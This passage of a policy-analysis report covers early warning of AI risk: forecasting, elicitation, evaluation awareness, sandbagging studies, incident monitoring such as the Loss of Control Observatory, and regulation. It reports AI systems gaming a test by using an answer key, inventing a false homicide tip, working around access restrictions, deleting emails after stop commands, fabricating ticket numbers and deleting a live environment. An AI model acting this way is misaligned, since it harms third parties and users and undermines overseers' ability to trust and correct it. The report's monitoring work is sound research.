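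However, they fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. The method can therefore predict how fast a visible ability will improve, but not when a new one will appear. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes a partial solution. On tasks where small models score close to zero, the researchers measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer, which was informative even when the models almost never produced that answer. The technique needs a correct answer that can be written down in advance, as with a mathematics problem. It is harder to apply to a task such as breaking into an unfamiliar network, because there may be countless ways to do it.

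Forecasts also go wrong when training methods change. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as the mix of pretraining data stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a model can score after the best available later training, given its pretraining compute. The estimate, based on thousands of results, is the score that only about 2% of models would exceed at each level of compute. When checked against newer models, it held to within 2 percentage points on four of six tests, but in mathematics newer models kept beating it with the same compute.

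Mathematics was also one of the areas where later training added most, while base models were already close to the limit on knowledge tests. Forecasts based on compute are therefore likely to be least reliable for abilities that depend heavily on later training. Planning and hacking are probably closer to mathematics than to general knowledge in this respect.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

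A low score may also mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Trying to bring it out, through instructions, tools, extra attempts or further training, is called elicitation. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, at which models became much better, without retraining, once people asked them to work step by step.

Methods that work on strong models may be useless on weak ones. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only once training compute reached about 10²³ operations. Training on tasks phrased as instructions hurt the performance of models with 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer, but improved it at 10²³. A tester who had tried either method on a small model would have had good reason to drop it, and would then have underestimated what a larger model could do.

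A test result therefore describes a model together with the help it had during the test, and the result can become outdated even if the weights stay the same. This is most serious for downloadable models, because the developer cannot recall them when somebody finds a better method.

Testers can reduce the gap by spending more effort on elicitation, repeating old tests when new tools appear, and leaving a safety margin. If better tools might later raise a model's level fourfold, a safeguard needed at threshold T should start when the measured level is T/4. With a doubling time of four months, developers reach T/4 eight months before T, so they have much less time to prepare the safeguard. The proper size of the margin is also a guess, since nobody can measure the effect of tools that do not exist yet.

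### Models that recognise a test

More effort by testers may not help if the model behaves differently in tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect recognition. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's other models.

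Elicitation affects this measurement too. Questions that brought out one model's ability to recognise tests worked less well on others, and could lower their scores by up to 0.08. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the scores measure how well models can recognise tests when prompted, not how often they do so unprompted.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, collected companies' own findings on how often models recognise, without being prompted, that they are being tested. Anthropic found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems from a common programming test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Models often leave it out of their written reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely mentioned being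 tested, but treats that rate as a lower bound. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning will probably miss many cases.

Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. A model took covert actions more often when OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar changes had at most small effects on downloadable reasoning models, and a 2025 study in which the direction of the effect varied between models. Testers may therefore be unable to tell whether a good result is genuine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment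 of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

If models do behave differently when they recognise a test, this can reverse the test's conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in real use. Repeating the test would only measure the misleading 5% more precisely. Testers have to compare the model's behaviour on the same tasks in a setting that looks like a test and in one close to real use.

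Capability scores can be too high or too low. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research test it was taking, then found and used the answer key, which inflates a score. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out that many safety plans take effect only when a test reveals a dangerous ability, so a model that hid one could also avoid the safeguards. Someone could train a model to sandbag. To find out whether auditors would notice, the researchers had one team train some of five models to underperform in tests and a second team try to identify them. The researchers thought basic monitoring would probably still catch 2025 models that sandbagged on their own, but considered such monitoring fragile.

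Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores alongside safety results, so that readers know which tests to trust less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which adjusting a model's internal activity made it behave in tests as it did with real users. Outsiders cannot do this with models whose weights a company keeps private.

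### Behaviour too rare for the test

Even a realistic test can miss rare behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't appear in n trials, testers can rule out only rates above about 3/n, the rate r at which the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − r)ⁿ, is 5%.

| Trials without a case | Rate could still be | Cases in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

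To bring the last figure down to one case, testers would need 30 million trials without a single case. Ten million uses is also a small number. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, which means at least 100 million uses on an average day.

Most tests are less informative than the table suggests because their trials are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same METR task usually all succeed or all fail. If 1,000 trials consist of 50 scenarios run 20 times each, and all runs of a scenario have the same result, they count as only 50 trials and the limit is 6% instead of 0.3%.

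Small samples can also hide weak abilities. A model that succeeds at an attack once in 1,000 attempts, on average, has about a 90% chance of scoring zero in a test of 100 attempts. An attacker who could make 10,000 attempts unnoticed would expect about ten successes.

Automation makes large samples easier to collect, at least for short tasks that a computer can mark. Testers can also look for conditions that provoke a rare behaviour instead of sampling typical conditions. This finds the behaviour much faster, but it does not show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

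### Models that outsiders have not seen

Independent testers can only measure models they have access to. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic had an internal model with nearly the same loss as Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November.

The delay comes straight out of the lead time. Suppose the best public model is at level L, and its developer reached that level internally s months ago. If progress is steady, the time left is

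d × log₂(T / L) − s,

where d is the doubling time and T the threshold. With the public model at a quarter of the threshold, a doubling time of four months and a delay of three months, five months remain instead of eight. If the doubling time is two months, only one month remains instead of four. The same delay therefore hides more progress when progress is fast, and it would hide more still if a company kept its best models for its own research.

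Testing before release does not solve this problem, because the company may already have used the model for months to write code and run experiments. Tests would have to happen before internal use begins, or the company would have to tell an outside body what its internal models can do. A company can observe its own internal models but not those of its competitors.

### Forecasts that were too slow

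Planners who cannot measure a future ability have to forecast it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly more progress than occurred.

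| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

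Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most, but did not expect a score of 97% until 2030. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread low scores. On this kind of curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. Many forecasters made the first error, so their misses are not independent evidence that people always underestimate AI. They may all have missed because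 the faster trend unexpectedly continued.

Other forecasts from the period did better or erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their largest miss was on the measure most directly related to a dangerous ability, the hacking test Cybench, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

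The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July 2026. At those rates, a development that the scenario expected in a year would take 16 to 18 months. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. As with robots, predictions about what AI can do can fail in different ways from predictions about how much people will use it.

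Better forecasters may help. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to less ordinary ones. One such question is whether an unreleased model will be able to evade oversight, since there are few precedents and companies keep much of the evidence secret. Until such forecasts have a track record, it is safer to plan for the fast end of the range than for the median. This may mean preparing earlier than necessary, but an ability that arrives three years ahead of the forecast, as happened on FrontierMath, may leave no time to prepare.

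## Watching systems already in use

Testers and forecasters examine a model before most people use it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that these early assessments cannot fully predict the model's effects, because harm depends on how people use it and connecting it to other tools can extend its abilities unexpectedly. A company may give an agent its passwords, connect it to twenty-year-old software and leave it running over a weekend, a combination that no tester thought to try.

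Systems also perform far more tasks in use than in tests, which can reveal behaviour too rare to show up in testing. If an agent misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, a service that handles a million tasks a day will have about ten cases daily, though there may be nobody looking for them.

### How an event becomes a report

Someone has to notice an incident, decide what kind it was, and report it to the people affected or the public. Someone else can then combine that report with others and look for a pattern.

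A case from 2026 shows how slow this can be. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the site gave no description of the killer.

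The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Better monitoring would have helped Anthropic find the tip sooner, and a fixed deadline would have limited how long it could then take to notify the police.

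The event is harder to classify. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or making destructive submissions, but had not forbidden it to send forms. The instructions were therefore partly at fault, but the model also invented a sighting, which nobody had asked it to do.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude sent sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic describes most of these as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task. The company rated the real-world impact as minimal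 and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The low impact of these events is a good reason not to treat them as emergencies, but they may still be valuable evidence. A false tip in a spam folder does no damage, but an agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle could do a great deal if it had more access.

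Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names was reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the company's account with the website owners' records. OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, but these could be usefully combined with Anthropic's cases only if both companies used the same definitions and had searched equally hard.

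### The Loss of Control Observatory

Outsiders can also collect reports without waiting for companies to publish them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, built a prototype called the Loss of Control Observatory, which gathers conversations with AI systems that users have posted on the social network X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how it works and what it found between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

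The Observatory looks for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from the developer's or user's. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned. A search collects posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include either an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model then discards the clearly irrelevant ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the rest and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. Posts that score at least 5 count as credible, and the researchers merge those that describe the same event.

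| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or higher | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

A post scores 5 if it includes a transcript or screenshot and an ordinary error is a less plausible explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so the total depends heavily on where the researchers set the cutoff. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9. To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict slightly more than they had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is reassuring, although 52 posts is a small sample.

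In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer who maintains the library rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incident, and most of the harm was limited or easy to repair.

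These cases show that some behaviour previously seen mainly in experiments also occurs in ordinary use. Field reports only partly avoid the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. In several of the posted conversations, Gemini's written reasoning treated an ordinary request as a test.

The sample is far from representative. People who post on X are disproportionately technology professionals, so it probably has too many reports about coding agents and too few from hospitals or schools. Employees may be unable to share their transcripts, and most users do not post about dull failures. Screenshots can also be faked, unlike links to shared conversations. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the Observatory to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. No single report is fully reliable, but researchers can use an unusual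 cluster to decide what to investigate.

The Observatory's main advantages over older collections such as the AI Incident Database are speed and coverage. Older collections rely largely on news stories and may take weeks or months to add a case, and the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents the Observatory found. Even the European Union's AI Act, which sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, is too slow for an emergency in which responders need information within hours.

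### The Amazon outage

The Observatory's data also include an outage whose cause is disputed. In December 2025, Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon Web Services was using internally, decided to delete and recreate a live computing environment. The result was a 13-hour outage at the company, which rents computing power to other businesses. According to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), the agent had been fixing a routine bug and chose this as the most efficient solution. The paper treats the outage as an example of a system that worked as designed but still caused harm in use.

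Amazon blamed user error. It said that misconfigured access controls had allowed broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said the disruption affected only one service in one region.

Both explanations can be true, since the agent chose a destructive solution and the permissions let it go ahead. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, Amazon's account concerns opportunity and the other concerns propensity. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the permissions, while researchers looking for signs of loss of control may be too ready to emphasise the agent's choice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the full details are not public and that a failure to foresee the consequences may explain the outage better than any covert aim.

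A database that allowed only one cause per incident would leave out part of what happened. It would be more useful to record separately what the agent was asked to do, what it did, what permissions it had and whether a person approved the step. Investigators could then count how often agents choose destructive solutions, including when access controls stop them.

### What a rising count means

The Observatory found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

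reported incidents = N × r × q

N is the number of tasks AI systems carry out, r is the share of tasks in which they misbehave, and q is the share of those cases that someone notices and reports. The table uses invented values to show four ways of getting from 65 to 319.

| Explanation | Tasks (N) | Misbehaviour per million tasks (r) | Share reported (q) | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1 million | 650 | 10% | 65 |
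| More use | 4.9 million | 650 | 10% | 319 |
| Worse behaviour | 1 million | 3,190 | 10% | 319 |
| Better detection | 1 million | 650 | 49% | 319 |
| Some of each | 1.7 million | 1,105 | 17% | 319 |

In the last row, each quantity has grown only 1.7-fold. Someone who attributed the whole increase to worse behaviour would overestimate the change in r almost threefold.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise in credible incidents with two measures of online discussion. Posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. Credible incidents grew much faster than either, so more discussion alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But neither comparison measures how much people used agents. Several new coding models came out during those months, as did OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents.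 The researchers accept that wider use, more capable models, different reporting habits or a change in the models' propensities could each have contributed.

Dividing the count by the number of tasks removes N but leaves r × q. Isolating r requires keeping detection constant, for example by applying the same search to random samples of transcripts from both months. Only organisations that have the transcripts can do this.

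The number of known incidents depends partly on how thoroughly developers search for them. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious.

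The choice of denominator matters just as much. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is fewer than 1 per 100 million, roughly 2,500 times lower. Most transcripts in the larger collection showed no sign of internet access, so Claude probably had no chance to break into anything in them. Including them makes the rate look more reassuring than it should.

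A better denominator is the number of opportunities for the behavior. For the "persistence" that Anthropic described in October, this would be the number of times an agent met a restriction, and the rate would be the share of those times in which it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. This rate would not rise merely because people used agents more or gave them longer tasks. It could still rise if agents met different kinds of restriction, so analysts would have to compare similar cases.

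Laboratory testers know the total number of runs from the start, so they can calculate how often a problem occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate in that exercise could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers gave the model a hacking task with its cybersecurity safeguards off.

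For systems in use, Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies for user numbers, the total volume of model use, a breakdown by sector and the extent to which applications use tools. Total volume is a coarse measure because it combines uses as different as requesting a recipe and running an agent with access to a database. More detailed figures would be more informative but could reveal commercial secrets or users' private conversations. There may be nobody who can supply the figures for models that people download and run on their own machines.

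### Evidence that outsiders can collect

Without those figures, outsiders must rely on traces that AI systems leave in public. Working through Arcadia Impact, Bollinger and colleagues examined whether open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information, could detect loss of control. They reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 experts in areas such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human-rights investigations.

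Bollinger and colleagues consider two threat models. In the first, an agent escapes from where it was running and acquires resources by itself, which would take abilities that current systems have not fully demonstrated. In the second, an institution deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. The researchers give priority to the second because it requires no new abilities. They identify twelve traces and rate how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would help detection.

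| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report disobedient or manipulative behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run large models | Medium | High |
| Explanations that do not match what the system did | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low (high with regulators' access) | High |
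| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security practices | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring patterns in how agents set up their infrastructure | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual sequences of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

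These ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has been able to check them against a confirmed case of loss of control. Shaffer Shane advised the project, so the high rating for user transcripts is not an independent endorsement of the Observatory.

Bollinger and colleagues are too optimistic about network traffic, which they call the most reliable place to detect a problem. They suggest that monitoring it requires no privileged access, because advanced models run at a small number of cloud companies, but they also acknowledge that those companies are the ones that can see the traffic. An outside researcher would need their cooperation, or a regulator's help, to monitor it.

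A more original suggestion from their interviews is to watch the operators as well as the agent. As an agent proves useful, people review its work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This is the passive form of loss of control, and the agent's logs may look normal while it happens. An employer could track how often staff reject or correct an agent's work. A falling rate might mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped checking, and the employer could plant a few errors to help tell which.

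Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open-source methods can reveal anomalies and help make the case for access to private data, but cannot by themselves detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The companies that build and run the systems hold much of the evidence that could confirm a loss of control, such as internal logs and records of what a model did at each step.

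## Who monitors, with what access and powers

Outsiders can learn what happens inside AI companies only from evidence that the companies choose to share or must disclose by law. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI themselves. They argued that new systems kept surprising governments, which gathered information too slowly and mostly through one-off meetings of experts.

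### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor AI much as they monitor inflation or road traffic. Governments would test for harmful faults in systems already on sale, follow research through publications and benchmark scores, and assess how mature AI had become in fields such as hacking. They would also track the computing power, data and money going into AI. Whittlestone and Clark thought tracking these inputs could sometimes give earlier warning than test results.

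Whittlestone and Clark had in mind a precedent from 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found that their accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. They wanted such tests to run continuously, because companies keep changing their systems after release.

Whittlestone and Clark singled out robotics as important but hard to measure, since test conditions vary, experiments are expensive and the hardware breaks. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held a yearly contest in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. Whittlestone and Clark understood that Amazon ended it because progress was slower than the company had hoped. They suggested that governments hold similar contests for industrial robots. If a government had kept Amazon's contest going, it would have more than a decade of comparable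 results to judge the robots of 2026 against.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the objectives and keep the data and tools, while universities and companies do some of the work. They expected that if governments left the job to others, companies would fund measurements that served their own interests. They also warned that a new measurement body might fail to reach the officials who make decisions, and advised starting with small projects that a department had already requested.

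The proposal was meant to provide early warning, but under a limit accepted in a footnote, governments would examine only what any customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to company information. That limit was reasonable for finding bias in commercial face recognition, but it would not work for loss of control in 2026, when the strongest models may spend months inside a company before anyone can buy them.

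### Who sees what

Much of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed now exists, but the bodies with the best access to models mostly lack legal powers.

| Body | What it sees | When | By what right | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own models, logs and experiments | From the first trial run | Ownership | Anything in their own company, nothing at a rival |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | What a company shows them | Usually shortly before release, at some companies also in between | Agreement with the company | Nothing |
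| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Many leading models, some with safeguards removed | Before and after release | Voluntary agreements | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that developers submit | Before and after release | Voluntary agreements | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Notifications, risk documents and incident reports | From notification onwards | EU AI Act | Documents, access to a model, corrective measures |
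| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | After incidents, and about every three months | State law | Reports, which the attorney general can enforce with fines |
| International bodies | Published research and what governments share | Mostly yearly | Consent of governments | Nothing |

AISI comes closest to the 2021 proposal. It tests successive models, publishes trends and employs its own researchers. In December it warned that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, drawing on pre-release tests that an ordinary customer could not have run. But a developer that disliked the results could stop submitting its models.

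CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it in 2025 and directed it towards standards and national security. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers, but nobody yet knows how well it will use them. No international body has the right to inspect an AI company. The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a shared summary of the evidence, but it depends on what companies and researchers disclose.

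### What developers have to report

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The notice can arrive before training has finished, making it the earliest warning under any of these laws. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach, which is useful because better training methods are making compute thresholds less reliable.

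Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand documents, examine a model and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

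California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model above the compute threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with less compute than that, so the law may not have required a report on them. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows much of California's law and takes effect in January 2027.

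California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly than the EU's rules do. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the market, so many of those duties may not apply to a model used only for the company's own research until it is released. California's summaries cover the period before release, but the company writes them and decides how to assess the risk.

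A company can also comply without promising much. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about the "frontier compliance framework" that supplements the company's safety policy. Calvin objects that the framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company needs the flexibility. That may be true, but a regulator who wants early warning needs to know beforehand which internal uses a company would consider too dangerous.

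Deadlines for reporting incidents are fairly short. The EU's code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and up to 15 for other cases. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

The definitions of a reportable incident probably matter more than the deadlines, because most of them require someone to have suffered serious harm. One category in California's law could give early warning. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not meet any of these definitions,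 since it hurt nobody and did not deceive Anthropic about its controls. Developers can mostly keep such near misses private, although they are the most useful evidence for spotting a trend.

Employees may notice a danger before their company reports it. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who comes across the same danger while doing other work is not covered and must rely on more general laws. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

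### Bills in Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law, though several members of Congress proposed one in 2026. A draft released in June would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A separate House bill followed three weeks after the draft and would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

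In July, Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties turned part of the June draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with greater duties for larger developers. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

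*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill. In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would clearly be better than no law, because it would override so much state law.

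A single federal regulator could compare all the leading companies, which California's emergency office may be poorly equipped to do. But if Congress replaced the state laws with a rule that applied only at public release, the government would lose the reports on internal use. Audits twice a year would not make up for that loss unless the auditors could also examine unreleased models.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

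No government would learn of a dangerous incident in another country through these laws. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

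Some have compared the alert channel between the U.S. and China to the Cold War hotline, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the two governments were still developing the channel. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes) reports that it would cover serious incidents involving each country's models, and that the governments also planned to exchange good practice in testing.

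A channel of this kind could prevent one government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other. Governments are much less likely to use it to warn each other of growing abilities, because doing so would reveal their companies' progress. Exchanging test methods may help more with tracking those abilities, since two countries can measure the same ability in the same way without sharing their scores.

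### What METR learned from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the company's own models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. It argues that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unknown severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic lists several weaknesses in its argument, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

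A commentary on cybersecurity, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. The company also disclosed that one of its automatic filters had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months, which shows that a company can miss a failure in its own safeguards for longer than it takes to develop several new models.

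In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low on behalf of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

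The reason for the verdict matters more for early warning than the verdict. If models are safe mainly because they are too weak to do great harm, each improvement makes them less safe. METR published the review 97 days after the date the report covered, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in between. In 97 days, an ability that doubles every four months grows 1.7-fold, and one that doubles every two months grows threefold.

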